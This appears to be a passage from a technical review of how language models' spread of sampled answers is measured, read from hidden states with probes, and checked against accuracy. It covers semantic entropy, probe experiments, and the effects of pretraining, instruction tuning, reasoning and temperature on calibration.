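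Estimates from 30 continuations are also noisy. If the true share of an answer is 50%, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, enough to make a flat line look jagged. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the movement in these curves was this kind of noise in *Forking Fast*. They analysed 100 multiple-choice questions with two 8-billion-parameter models, using 200 continuations per candidate token. For a reasoning model with longer texts, they resampled at every sentence instead of every token. The work took 1.77 billion tokens, or about 9 million per answer.

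If noise comes only from sampling, four times as many samples should halve the difference between two estimates of the same distribution. The measured differences shrank almost exactly that fast. With hundreds of samples, most of each curve was flat or drifted slowly, but a few sharp breaks remained. So the breaks are real, and much of the token-to-token variation in analyses with fewer samples is sampling noise.

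Pooling samples from neighbouring tokens in the flat stretches between breaks reduces the number of samples needed. With 30 samples at every fourth token, pooling improved the estimates about as much as taking 3.3 times as many samples. At the largest breaks, however, the raw estimates were slightly better. The method's 90% intervals were also too narrow, containing the observed values only 48% to 64% of the time. An AI agent, Goodfire's Silico, produced the research and the first draft under human direction.

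### Grouping answers by meaning

Continuations that end in the same answer are easy to identify for multiple-choice questions, but free text requires a rule for deciding when two answers mean the same thing. The best-known rule comes from *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), in which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues set out to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary.

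Their rule uses entailment: two answers mean the same if each implies the other. A language model judges each pair. The program takes the sampled answers one at a time, puts each into an existing group if it matches an answer there, and otherwise starts a new group. If *p*(*C*) is the probability of group *C*, the semantic entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*(*C*) log *p*(*C*).

The entropy is zero when all the answers mean the same thing and rises as they divide among more groups. For the treaty probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.80, using natural logarithms.

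The entropy depends on the rule for grouping answers. Suppose a model answers the treaty question ten times, with "1887" four times, "the late 1880s" three times and "1889" three times. Each year implies "the late 1880s", which implies neither year, so the two-way rule makes three groups and the entropy is 1.09. A looser rule might group two answers if either implies the other. If the program processes "1887" first and compares later answers with the first member of each group, "the late 1880s" joins that group, "1889" starts another, and the entropy is 0.61. If it processes "the late 1880s" first, both years join that group and the entropy is zero.

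The looser rule is not transitive. For example, "1887" matches "the late 1880s", which matches "1889", but "1887" does not match "1889". *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a survey of uncertainty methods, points out that all methods of this type assume transitive matching. Even the two-way rule can violate that assumption if the judging model makes mistakes.

Other methods turn each answer into a list of numbers and group answers whose lists are close together. These methods need a cut-off for closeness. In *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026), a lower cut-off means that answers must be closer to share a group. Kernel language entropy uses degrees of similarity instead of firm groups, so two answers can be related without being equivalent. That helps with an answer like "the late 1880s", which is related to "1887" but less specific. The result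 still depends on which similarities are counted, since "The treaty came into force in 1887" and "The treaty came into force in 1889" share almost every word but give different dates. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) holds, as its title indicates, that answers should be compared by whether they are factually equivalent.

Automatic groupings also differ from those people make. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared a person's groupings with those from two automatic methods, a version of the two-way rule with a language model as judge and a method based on numerical similarity. On three measures where 1 is perfect agreement, the two methods scored between 0.60 and 0.88.

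Small samples also create a bias, because they miss rare answers. Ten samples have a 35% chance of missing an answer with a probability of 10%. For the treaty probabilities, the entropy calculated from ten samples averages about 0.69 instead of 0.80. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* cites work showing that the two usual ways of estimating semantic entropy both give values that are too low. More samples would help, but each new answer must also be compared with earlier ones. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a statistical method that detects hallucinations just as well with 41% fewer samples on average.

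All of this also applies to probes, because a probe trained on measured entropy can at best learn the spread as a particular grouping rule defines it, including the rule's mistakes.

### Reading the spread before the answer

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Jannik Kossen and colleagues looked for semantic entropy in a model's hidden states. For each question, they saved the hidden states from one answer, then sampled ten more answers at temperature 1 and calculated their semantic entropy. They sorted the questions into high and low entropy and trained a linear classifier to predict the group from the saved hidden states. The training needs no answer key because the labels come from the variation among the model's own answers.

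On short answers from models including Llama-2 7B and 70B, the probes separated high from low entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95. They scored only slightly lower when they used the hidden state from before the model had written anything. Some of the highest scores came from a dataset of biomedical questions, many of which are yes-or-no questions that leave little room for answers to vary. A probe could do well there just by recognizing the type of question.

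The researchers therefore tested whether a probe would follow a change in entropy when the question stayed the same. They added a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, which raised Llama-2 7B's accuracy from 26% to 78% and cut its average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimated probability of high entropy, previously concentrated around 90%, also fell, even though the probe had not been trained on prompts with such passages. This is evidence against the probe recognizing only question types. But the passage also made the questions easier, so the probe could be tracking how easy a question is rather than how much the model's answers would vary.

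Classifying entropy as high or low gives far less information than a distribution. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, predicted a finer quantity, the pair agreement described earlier, which is the chance that two of the model's answers would agree. They trained linear probes on 500 questions and tested them on others, using four base models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. On school mathematics problems, the probe scores at the end of the question had a rank correlation of 0.68 to 0.75 with the measured agreement. Given two problems, the probes identified the one with higher agreement 75% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlations were lower, from 0.38 to 0.68, on multiple-choice tests about social bias and safety.

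A model's hidden state can indicate that its answers will vary without indicating what they will be, so the mathematics result is consistent with the view that models usually cannot predict their answers before they reason. As with the added passages, the probe might also be detecting how hard each problem looks.

When answers are numbers, researchers can predict more of their distribution from hidden states. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, gave Llama-2 7B series of numbers to continue and sampled 100 next values for each series. They then trained a small neural network to predict seven quantiles of those values from the hidden states at the end of the series. A quantile is a value below which a given share of the samples fall, so the interval between the 5% and 95% quantiles should contain 90%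 of the samples.

On artificial series, the predicted 90% intervals contained between 90.5% and 91.3% of the model's samples. On real data, such as numbers of births and airline passengers, the figure depended on how much the test series resembled the training series:

| Training data | Share of samples inside the 90% interval |
|---|---|
| Other series from the same real datasets | 88.5% |
| Series from different real datasets | 82.1% |
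| Artificial series only | 67.7% |

A probe can recover much of the shape of a model's distribution, but it becomes overconfident about that distribution when the data are unfamiliar. These percentages measure how often Llama's own samples fell inside the interval, not how often the next real value did. Because the probe was more flexible than a linear one and the hidden states contain the input series, some of its success could come from making its own forecast that resembles Llama's, rather than from reading a spread that Llama had already computed.

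### Predicting the whole distribution in mid-reasoning

To train the mid-reasoning probes mentioned earlier, Zur and colleagues ran Forking Paths Analysis on ten algebra word problems from AQuA, a multiple-choice dataset, using Llama-3.2 3B. This gave them an outcome distribution *o* to pair with the hidden state at each token. They trained a linear probe to produce a predicted distribution *q* from the hidden state and tested it on token positions left out of training.

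They scored the predictions by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is

KL = Σ *o*(*a*) log [*o*(*a*) / *q*(*a*)],

where the sum runs over the possible answers *a*. It is zero when the two distributions are the same. It is also the amount by which *q* does worse, on the logarithmic score, than a forecaster who knows *o*, if the answers really come from *o*. For a sense of scale, suppose the true distribution is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). A prediction of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) has a KL loss of about 0.10, and (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) has a loss of about 0.18.

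A good score might mean only that the text so far makes the final answer fairly obvious. Zur and colleagues therefore gave the same text to a different model, Gemma-2 2B, and trained a second probe to predict Llama's distribution from Gemma's hidden states. Gemma's states contain information about the text but not about Llama's internal computation. The losses at the eighth layer, with two simple baselines, were:

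| Prediction of Llama's outcome distribution | KL loss |
|---|---|
| Probe on Llama's hidden states | 0.11 |
| Probe on Gemma's hidden states | 0.19 |
| Always the majority answer | 0.85 |
| Equal probability for every answer | 1.53 |

Both probes did best around the middle layers. In later layers, the loss stayed low for Llama and rose for Gemma. Zur and colleagues conclude that Llama's hidden states may carry information about its future answers beyond what is in the text.

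The text itself accounts for most of the success. Moving from the majority baseline to the Gemma probe cuts the loss by 0.66, and moving on to the Llama probe cuts it by another 0.08. The evidence for private information in Llama's hidden states is that last 0.08. (The baseline figure is a little soft. Strictly, a prediction that puts everything on one answer has an infinite KL loss whenever another answer is possible, so 0.85 must depend on some small probability given to the other answers.)

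The loss for the uniform guess suggests that the test was also easier than it sounds. That loss equals the logarithm of the number of possible answers minus the average entropy of the true distributions. Assuming natural logarithms, a loss of 1.53 means the average entropy was only 0.08 with five possible outcomes, or 0.26 with six. At most positions, then, Llama was already nearly certain to give one particular answer, and the probe had to identify which one. A low average loss is weak evidence of how well the probe did at the positions where the outcome was still open, which matter most for a statement of uncertainty.

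### What a stronger test would need

Ten problems is a small sample, even if they contain many tokens. The held-out data consisted of token positions, which may well come from the same ten texts as the training data. Bigelow and colleagues found in 2026 that outcome distributions hardly change over long stretches of a text, so if the texts are shared, a held-out token usually has neighbours in the training set with almost the same distribution. A probe could then do well by identifying which stretch of which text a token came from. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) avoids this problem by testing each probe only on questions that were not in its training data, because hidden states from one chain of thought are strongly correlated.

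Recognizing the text would help both probes, so it can't by itself explain why Llama's probe did better. But Gemma-2 2B is a smaller model from a different family, and its hidden states are shorter lists of numbers. It may also be worse at algebra. A probe on a larger model might close the 0.08 gap or even predict Llama's answers better than the probe on Llama's own hidden states does.

One remedy is to run the comparison in both directions, as Kadavath and colleagues did with models' predictions of their own success. Researchers would predict Llama's distribution from each model's hidden states, then do the same for Gemma's. If each model's hidden states best predicted its own distribution, a difference in general ability could not explain the result.

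A probe also needs to be compared with the strongest available predictor that uses only the text. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), probes predicted whether a model's eventual answer would be correct from texts that had not yet stated an answer. Probes on hidden states had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.64 for a classifier that used the words in the prompt and the response so far. But they did not beat every predictor that used the visible text, and a fine-tuned language model was a stronger baseline. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), four simple features of a logic problem, including its number of premises and the length of the prompt, predicted correctness on new kinds of problem better than any probe on hidden states from before the model began to write. These experiments concern correctness, but a probe for spread could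 also rely on difficulty.

A convincing version of the Llama experiment would therefore use hundreds of problems, split the data by question, and compare the probe with a large model fine-tuned to predict the distribution from the text alone. It would report the loss separately for positions where the outcome was still open. It could also train probes on shuffled labels and on random noise, as *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) does, because success on either would reveal a flaw in the experiment.

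The evidence is stronger for the amount of spread than for the full distribution. The probes for semantic entropy and for pair agreement both worked on questions outside their training data, across several models and datasets. Nobody has yet shown the same for the full distribution over verbal answers in the middle of reasoning.

### Alternatives that the model does not write

A more general weakness of probes is that they are trained models themselves, so a flexible one may learn to solve part of the task instead of finding a solution already present in the hidden state. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues avoided trained classifiers for this reason in *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025; published at ICLR 2026). They asked whether a model that writes one correct answer also holds information about another correct answer that it doesn't write.

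The researchers trained small models, the size of the smallest GPT-3, to find paths through networks. Each prompt listed the connections in random order, and the model had to write a path from a fixed start to a fixed goal. Every network had two correct paths and a decoy that shared no intermediate points. A separate neural network compressed all the hidden states from the prompt into one of a limited set of codes, and another did the same for the paths. The researchers could then calculate the mutual information between the codes, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

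For paths of four points, when a model trained in the standard way wrote one correct path, its earlier hidden states had 7.6 times as much mutual information with the other correct path as with the decoy. For paths of six points, which the model solved only 60% of the time, the ratio was 1.45. Training the model to predict several tokens at once raised its accuracy on these longer paths to 85% and the ratio to 1.82. The prompt listed the connections for all three paths, so their presence in the text cannot explain the difference between the other correct path and the decoy.

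The result shows that a model's internal computation can distinguish an unused correct answer from a wrong one. It does not show how likely the model was to choose that answer, so it does not measure the outcome distribution. The prompts also contained everything needed to work out both paths, whereas a question about a treaty's date doesn't list the candidate dates.

The same experiments measured the mutual information between the prompt's hidden states and the model's later states, at increasing distances from the prompt. In an artificial language with mostly local grammar rules, it fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. In path-finding it stayed high, and for short paths it was higher for the second intermediate point than for the first, as if the model worked backwards from the goal. These results suggest that how much a hidden state contains about a distant answer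 depends on whether computing that answer early helps with the task, so a method that works for one-word trivia answers may not work for a final answer thousands of tokens away.

### Decodable does not mean used

Even a perfect readout would not show whether the model uses the information. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested this with rhyming couplets. They gave models a first line such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and trained linear probes to predict the rhyming word at the end of the second line. At the line break, before the second line began, the probes predicted this word much better than they predicted words the same distance ahead in ordinary text. This signal was clear in the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models.

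Ma and Rui then replaced the hidden state at the line break with one from a couplet that had a different rhyme. If the model relied on the information there, its second line should switch to the new rhyme. In an experiment with five pairs of prompts, Gemma-3 27B switched 63% of the time at the most effective layer. In Qwen3 32B and Llama-3.1 70B, the replacement had almost no effect at any layer. Replacing the hidden state at the last word of the first line did change the rhyme in both, so these two models were getting the rhyme from that word rather than from the information the probes had found at the line break.

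Hidden states could carry information about a model's spread in the same way. A rare name or ambiguous wording in a question affects the hidden states, and a probe can learn that such questions get varied answers, even if nothing in the model uses that information to estimate its own uncertainty.

Steering experiments don't settle the matter, even though they change what the model does. Zur and colleagues found that steering towards an answer worked best at tokens where the answer was already fairly likely. Across token positions, the correlation between the logarithms of steering success and outcome probability was 0.57 in the word problem about the book and averaged 0.64 over four problems. They chose these problems because the model's most common answer came up only 40% to 60% of the time. Within each text, steering success and outcome probability both drop sharply at about the same token,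 and any two series that did so would be correlated. The number of independent observations is therefore much closer to four than to the hundreds of tokens involved.

A larger experiment by Yu and colleagues suggests a simple reason for the correlation. They built a steering direction for Gemma-3 4B by subtracting the hidden states for wrong answers from those for correct ones. Steering in this direction favoured whichever of two answers was already likelier, even when that answer was wrong. Steering therefore seems to amplify the model's existing preference, so its success depends on the outcome distribution whether or not the model has any internal estimate of that distribution.

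Zur and colleagues also calculated their steering direction separately from the probe, mostly from late tokens where the final answer had probably already appeared. Their steering results therefore cannot show that the model uses the information the probe found. To test that, researchers would have to change the hidden state along the probe's own direction, resample the answers, and check whether the distribution shifted as the probe predicted.

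How much this matters depends on who states the uncertainty. A developer who wants to display a probe's estimate next to each answer needs only a probe that works on new questions, even if the model doesn't use the information. If the model is to state its own uncertainty, the information must also influence the words it writes, and a probe alone cannot show that it does.

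## When the spread matches how often the model is right

Even a perfect reading of a model's outcome distribution helps a user only if the distribution matches how often the model is right. Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple proposed a theory of when the two should match and tested it on many combinations of model, dataset and response style.

They define a model's semantic confidence as the share of samples that give the most common answer, after grouping replies by meaning. In the treaty example it is 70%. A model is calibrated in this sense if its semantic confidence matches how often the most common answer is right.

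Semantic confidence has a small built-in bias, because the same samples are used to choose the answer and measure its share. Suppose a model has ten equally likely answers to a question. Each has a true share of 10%, but the largest group in 50 samples will contain about 17% of them on average, because the answer that happens to appear most often is chosen. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) avoids the bias by choosing the answer and measuring its share separately. In tests on five commercial models, the two methods agreed on easy questions, but the separate measurement gave a smaller calibration error on hard ones. Some apparent overconfidence on hard questions may therefore come from this bias.

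### Why predicting text might calibrate answers

A base model learns by minimizing the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each actual next token. This loss is the logarithmic score applied to tokens. Training does not group answers by meaning or reward a correct level of confidence in them, so calibrated answers would be a by-product.

Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a miscalibrated model would be missing an easy way to lower its loss. Suppose its top answer has a probability of 70% on a set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. A simple rule would help: whenever the top answer has 70%, multiply the probability of every string that expresses it by 0.64, then rescale so that all the probabilities add up to 1. The top answer now has 60%. The choice of wording stays the same, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" shrink by the same factor. The average loss per answer falls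 by

0.6 × log(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.023.

More generally, let *c* be the probability of the top answer on a set of questions and *a* the share of them on which it is right. Multiplying that answer's probability by *e*^τ and rescaling changes the average loss by

log(1 − *c* + *c* × *e*^τ) − *a* × τ.

At τ = 0, where the model is unchanged, the slope of this expression is *c* − *a*. The curve bends upwards everywhere, so τ = 0 is its lowest point exactly when *c* = *a*. Nakkiran and colleagues prove, for all levels of confidence together, that a model's top answers are perfectly calibrated if and only if no reweighting of this kind lowers its loss, even one that uses a different factor at each level.

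The rule changes whole answers, but a language model can only adjust the next token. To carry out the rule, it would have to multiply the probability of each possible next token by

1 − *g* + *g* × *e*^τ

and rescale, where *g* is the chance that the text, continued from that token, ends in the top answer. This is easy when the model answers directly. While it writes "The treaty came into force in", the choice of words has no bearing on the year, so *g* is the same for every candidate token and the rescaling cancels the factor. The whole adjustment falls on the year itself, and by then the next-token probabilities show which year is likeliest.

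In a chain of thought, part of the adjustment would apply to tokens in the middle of the reasoning, such as the opening bracket that mostly led GPT-3.5 to $3,528 in the electricity problem. The model would need to detect which final answer the bracket leads to when it reaches that point. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect a base model to be calibrated when it can predict its own distribution of answers before it starts writing, even if it doesn't know which answer is right.

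They have proved only part of this argument:

- The equivalence between calibration and the lack of a helpful reweighting is a theorem. It also has an approximate version for models that are nearly calibrated.
- For the step from answers to tokens, they prove that a small circuit could compute the adjusted probabilities, given the original ones and the values of *g*. This shows that the rule is simple to express, which is weaker than showing that a model would learn it.
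- They assume that pretraining leaves no easily learned improvement unused. Earlier theoretical work proves a related result, that training a slightly larger network removes the improvements a small one could represent.

The theory also requires the test questions to resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised by miscalibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. When people often repeat a false claim, a model that predicts their text well will give that claim a high probability.

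### Base models that answer directly

The experiments included more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. Two of the four datasets were mathematical. GSM8K has school word problems, and OpenMathInstruct-2 has mostly competition-level ones. The other two were OpenAI's SimpleQA, which has short factual questions, and TriviaQA. The researchers used up to 10,000 questions from each dataset and drew 50 answers per question at temperature 1. They asked the models for a word or phrase, a full sentence or, on the mathematical datasets, a chain of thought.

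Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Calibration error was not clearly related to accuracy, and even models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated. The style of answer made little difference, as the theory predicts, since a full sentence can be worded in many ways without changing the answer.

A small model can be well calibrated because calibration does not require it to know much. If its top answers each get 5% of the samples and are right 5% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated. A larger model has high semantic confidence on more questions, and its accuracy on them matches that confidence.

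Image classifiers, which are also neural networks, are often badly overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference between them and language models to how developers train them. Developers of language models watch the loss on unseen text and stop before it rises, while developers of classifiers care about the error rate and often keep training after the loss on new images starts rising.

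### What instruction tuning changes

Many of the instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, and most of those were overconfident. The theory covers only models trained on the log loss, so this result is consistent with it but doesn't strictly follow from it.

To see which stage of training harmed calibration, Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base version of Mistral 7B with two further-trained versions. The first had gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to predict example responses using the same loss as in pretraining. The second had also gone through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two responses. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. In the abstract of their ICLR 2026 paper, Nakkiran and colleagues write that "instruction-tuning procedures" break calibration,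 but in an earlier version of the paper they named reinforcement learning. The Mistral comparison supports a narrower claim than the new wording, because supervised fine-tuning is also instruction tuning and the fine-tuned version without DPO was better calibrated.

A calculation shows why rewards for correct answers push towards overconfidence. Take a set of questions that a model cannot tell apart, on which one candidate answer is right 60% of the time and another 40%. If the model gives the first answer with probability *p* and earns 1 for each correct reply, its expected reward is

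0.6*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) = 0.4 + 0.2*p*.

This is highest at *p* = 1, so a model trained long enough on this reward would always give the first answer. The log loss, by contrast, is lowest at *p* = 0.6. Like the absolute-difference score, the reward favours false certainty.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured the size of the effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. When a model answers directly with one letter, the token probabilities they used are also its outcome distribution at temperature 1. The average ECE, taken over all four options, was 0.06 for the base models and 0.19 for the instruction-tuned ones. Adding the chat template, the formatting that marks who is speaking,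 raised the instruction-tuned average to 0.22. The increase varied widely between models. Llama 3.1 70B went from 0.06 as a base model to 0.11 when instruction-tuned with the template, while Gemma 3 4B went from 0.06 to 0.42.

*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) compares three ways of further training Qwen3-4B on the same data. Supervised fine-tuning cut the model's average calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034, whereas DPO and GRPO (a common reinforcement learning method) made its confidence less reliable. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the result suggests that supervised fine-tuning can reverse the damage that reinforcement learning does to calibration. However, on open questions the paper measured confidence as the probability of "Yes" when the model was asked whether its answer was correct, and the training data included the same question.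 Supervised fine-tuning therefore trained the model directly on the confidence being measured, and the result does not show that a model's spread over answers recovers by itself.

Further reinforcement learning does not always harm calibration much. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained three models on 10,000 questions with a reward for correctness alone. Average calibration error over four question-answering datasets went from 0.173 to 0.186 for Llama, from 0.259 to 0.258 for Qwen and from 0.201 to 0.206 for Mistral. All three models were far from calibrated before this training. The researchers also calculated confidence as *e* to the power of minus the semantic entropy, which gives 0.45 instead of 0.70 for the treaty probabilities, so their figures cannot be compared directly with those of Nakkiran and colleagues. They point out that the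 correctness reward gives every wrong answer zero, whether or not the wrong answers agree, so a model can learn to repeat one wrong answer without losing any reward. To prevent this, they add a reward for agreement among correct samples and disagreement among wrong ones.

### Chain of thought and the weak majority

Base models that were calibrated on mathematics when they answered without reasoning became miscalibrated when they reasoned before answering. Unexpectedly, they were underconfident rather than overconfident.

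Suppose a model works through 100 school problems, 50 times each. On every problem, 30 runs give the right answer, and the other 20 contain slips that each lead to a different wrong number. The most common answer is always right but has only a 60% share, so semantic confidence is 40 points too low. Two runs on the same problem agree only about 36% of the time, while a single run is right 60% of the time, so the answers are overdispersed in the sense used for weather ensembles.

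The 60% is exactly the probability that one randomly chosen reply is right, but it is far too low as the probability that the most common answer is right. Someone who reads one particular reply wants to know whether its answer is right, which it certainly is if it belongs to the majority and certainly isn't otherwise. Saying "I'm 60% sure" would be misleading in both cases, even though it correctly describes how the model behaves.

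The theory explains why pretraining does not close this gap. To raise the probability of the right answer from 60% to nearly 100%, the model would have to detect each mistake before making it and lower that mistake's probability.

Instruction-tuned models using a chain of thought were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct problems. One likely reason is that more of the errors on harder problems come from a mistaken approach, which can lead to the same wrong answer every time, whereas random slips lead to different wrong answers.

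Nakkiran and colleagues tested whether a model can predict its own answers by training a small add-on with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the model's weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. For each of five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and each of the three styles of reply, they sampled 50 answers to each GSM8K problem. They then trained a very small, rank-8 LoRA to produce those final answers directly from the question. For chain-of-thought replies, this meant skipping the reasoning. On 2,000 held-out problems, they measured the KL divergence between the original model's outcome distribution and the LoRA's prediction. The test needs no answer key, because the LoRA only has to match what the model would answer.

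The link between poor self-prediction and poor calibration, mentioned earlier, fits the theory, but it rests on only 15 data points. Most of the points with high divergence and high calibration error come from chain-of-thought answers, so another difference between reasoning and direct answers could produce the same pattern. The most informative point is the 0.5-billion-parameter model answering in full sentences, because it wrote no chain of thought, yet the LoRA failed to predict its answers and its calibration was poor.

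### Reasoning models and the 2026 evidence

The largest follow-up partly contradicts these results. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) collected 685,000 long answers to scientific and mathematical questions, ten per prompt. They report that agreement among final answers remained well calibrated in instruction-tuned and reasoning models, even on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions where answers averaged about 2,400 tokens.

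Differences in method could account for some of this. On multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues asked the model about each option separately, so confidence measured how consistently it judged that option right or wrong. Three of the four options are wrong, and a model can often reject a wrong option without being able to identify the right one. Their main summary statistic is the correlation between confidence and accuracy across the bins of the reliability diagram. If answers at 10%, 50% and 90% confidence were right 30%, 50% and 70% of the time, the correlation would be perfect, but the model would still be overconfident by 20 points at 90% confidence. They also report ECE and publish the diagrams, which they describe as well aligned. They left out base models, so their study cannot show whether instruction tuning had worsened the match between confidence and accuracy.

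Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, reaches a much less favourable conclusion. In that study, 53 participants in a graduate course drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1 from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. These were the results on GPQA:

| Model and prompt | Average share of top answer | Accuracy of top answer | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, plain prompt | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
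| GPT-4.1 mini, chain of thought | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4.1, plain prompt | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.41 |

The full GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of samples on 77% of the cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record which version of each model they used. Ding repeated the main comparison on 48 questions with fixed versions and one prompt. GPT-4.1 was again more consistent than the mini model, and the two were equally accurate. An exploratory check on three Claude models, the newest of them Opus 4.7, found the same overconfidence. Shuffling the options showed that part of the agreement came from the models favouring a position in the list, regardless of the answer there. Müller and colleagues asked about each option separately to remove that preference, which may be another reason the two studies differ on the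 same benchmark.

Chain of thought improved calibration in Ding's study. This probably doesn't contradict Nakkiran and colleagues, who predict only that chain of thought removes the mechanism that calibrates base models. Post-training had probably already disrupted that mechanism in GPT-4.1 mini. The table also shows that calibration improved because accuracy rose by 6 points to match the top answer's share, which hardly changed.

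Models trained to reason show both tendencies. Althoubi switched reasoning on and off in the same Qwen3 models and took eight samples per problem. Averaged over five benchmarks and two model sizes, fewer than half the samples were right on 37% of problems without reasoning and 14% with it. On the open-ended mathematics sets, reasoning also cut the number of different answers to between 43% and 65% of the number without it. So reasoning removes many of the scattered errors that made base models underconfident. The remaining errors match each other more often, as described earlier, so a high share of samples giving the same answer can be misleading.

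When a model reasons before answering, agreement between samples still ranks its answers better than the alternatives do. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. A chain of thought made the probability of the answer tokens worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, because the reasoning had already implied the answer. Agreement among ten samples stayed reliable and often improved. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also finds that agreement rises with accuracy across 36 combinations of model and dataset, but notes that agreement is not itself a probability of being correct.

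When a base model answers directly, the share of its top answer can serve as a probability without correction. For the models people use, it is better to recalibrate that share first on questions with known answers. It may be too high or too low, depending on the model and the task. In *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025), where models judged other models' answers, agreement was higher than accuracy for the Llama models and lower than accuracy for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen.

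### Other answers and smaller groups

The main results cover only the most common answer. Nakkiran and colleagues do not expect the full distribution to be calibrated in general, because their theory suggests that correcting every answer's probability would require a family of reweightings too large for a model to learn from examples. If a base model gives its top answer 70% and its second answer 20%, there is good reason to believe the first figure but much less reason to believe the second. A statement like "and if not, it was probably 1889" therefore has weaker support.

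A model that is calibrated on a dataset can still make serious errors on parts of it. Suppose a model has a semantic confidence of 95% on each of 100 questions and is right on 95 of them. It is perfectly calibrated on this dataset, but on the other five questions it gives a wrong answer in 95% of samples. A calibrated model can therefore make self-consistent errors, as long as there are few enough of them.

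An extension of the theory suggests which groups of questions are at risk of miscalibration. Nakkiran and colleagues show that a model should be calibrated on each of two datasets if it can predict its own answers and tell which dataset a question comes from. The same reasoning should apply to groups within a dataset. A model can easily distinguish questions about treaties from questions about capital cities, so pretraining could correct its confidence on each topic separately. It can't do the same for, say, questions where the model's sources happen to repeat the same mistake, because nothing in those questions distinguishes them from others. If something did, the model could lower its loss by giving the mistaken answers less probability.

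### Temperature as an objection

Changing the temperature changes a model's semantic confidence without changing what the model knows. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports a test on a forecasting model in which agreement fell from 66% to 30% as the temperature rose from 0.2 to 2.0, while accuracy barely changed until about 1.6. A number that depends on a setting is hard to interpret as the model's degree of belief.

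For base models, there is a good reason to choose temperature 1. The training loss scores the probabilities the model computes, which are the ones used at that temperature. If pretraining calibrates a model's answers, it does so at temperature 1 and, except by coincidence, at no other. Choosing 1 is therefore no more arbitrary than checking a weather forecast as the forecaster issued it.

Instruction-tuned models have no such reference point, because the later stages of training optimize something else, so the best temperature has to be found from data. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, calibration error was highest at temperature 0 and lowest near 0.7 for most models. Lamb et al. (2025) found in *Semantic-Level Confidence Calibration of Language Models via Temperature Scaling* that fitting a single temperature improved the calibration of semantic confidence on question-answering datasets. This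 post-processing needs questions with known answers.

Unlike a correction applied afterwards, temperature affects every token, including those in the reasoning, so it can change which answers the model reaches. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) reports that raising the temperature lowers the accuracy of single samples but improves the accuracy of a majority vote over many, up to an optimum that is often near 1, so the best temperature for the vote may not be the best for someone who reads only one reply. The choice of confidence measure also matters more once the temperature has been fitted. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026), several measures of semantic confidence were almost interchangeable at the default temperature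 but much less closely correlated at the fitted one.

Raising the temperature also does little when a model is nearly certain of a wrong answer. If two single-token answers have probabilities of 99.9% and 0.1% at temperature 1, the first still has about 97% at temperature 2. A temperature high enough to make that answer look doubtful would also shift probability away from the model's correct answers on other questions.

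## Probes trained to predict whether an answer is correct

Researchers train a correctness probe on model answers they have graded right or wrong, and the probe learns to predict the grade from the model's hidden state. This requires knowing the right answers, whereas a probe for the model's spread can be trained on the model's own samples without them. The correctness probe outputs the probability that an answer is correct, which is closer to what a user wants and can be low even when every sample agrees. For example, if a model always gives the year a treaty was signed when someone asks when it came into force, a correctness probe could learn from graded examples that such answers are often wrong.

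The grades come from outside the model, however, and they supply part of the probe's calibration.

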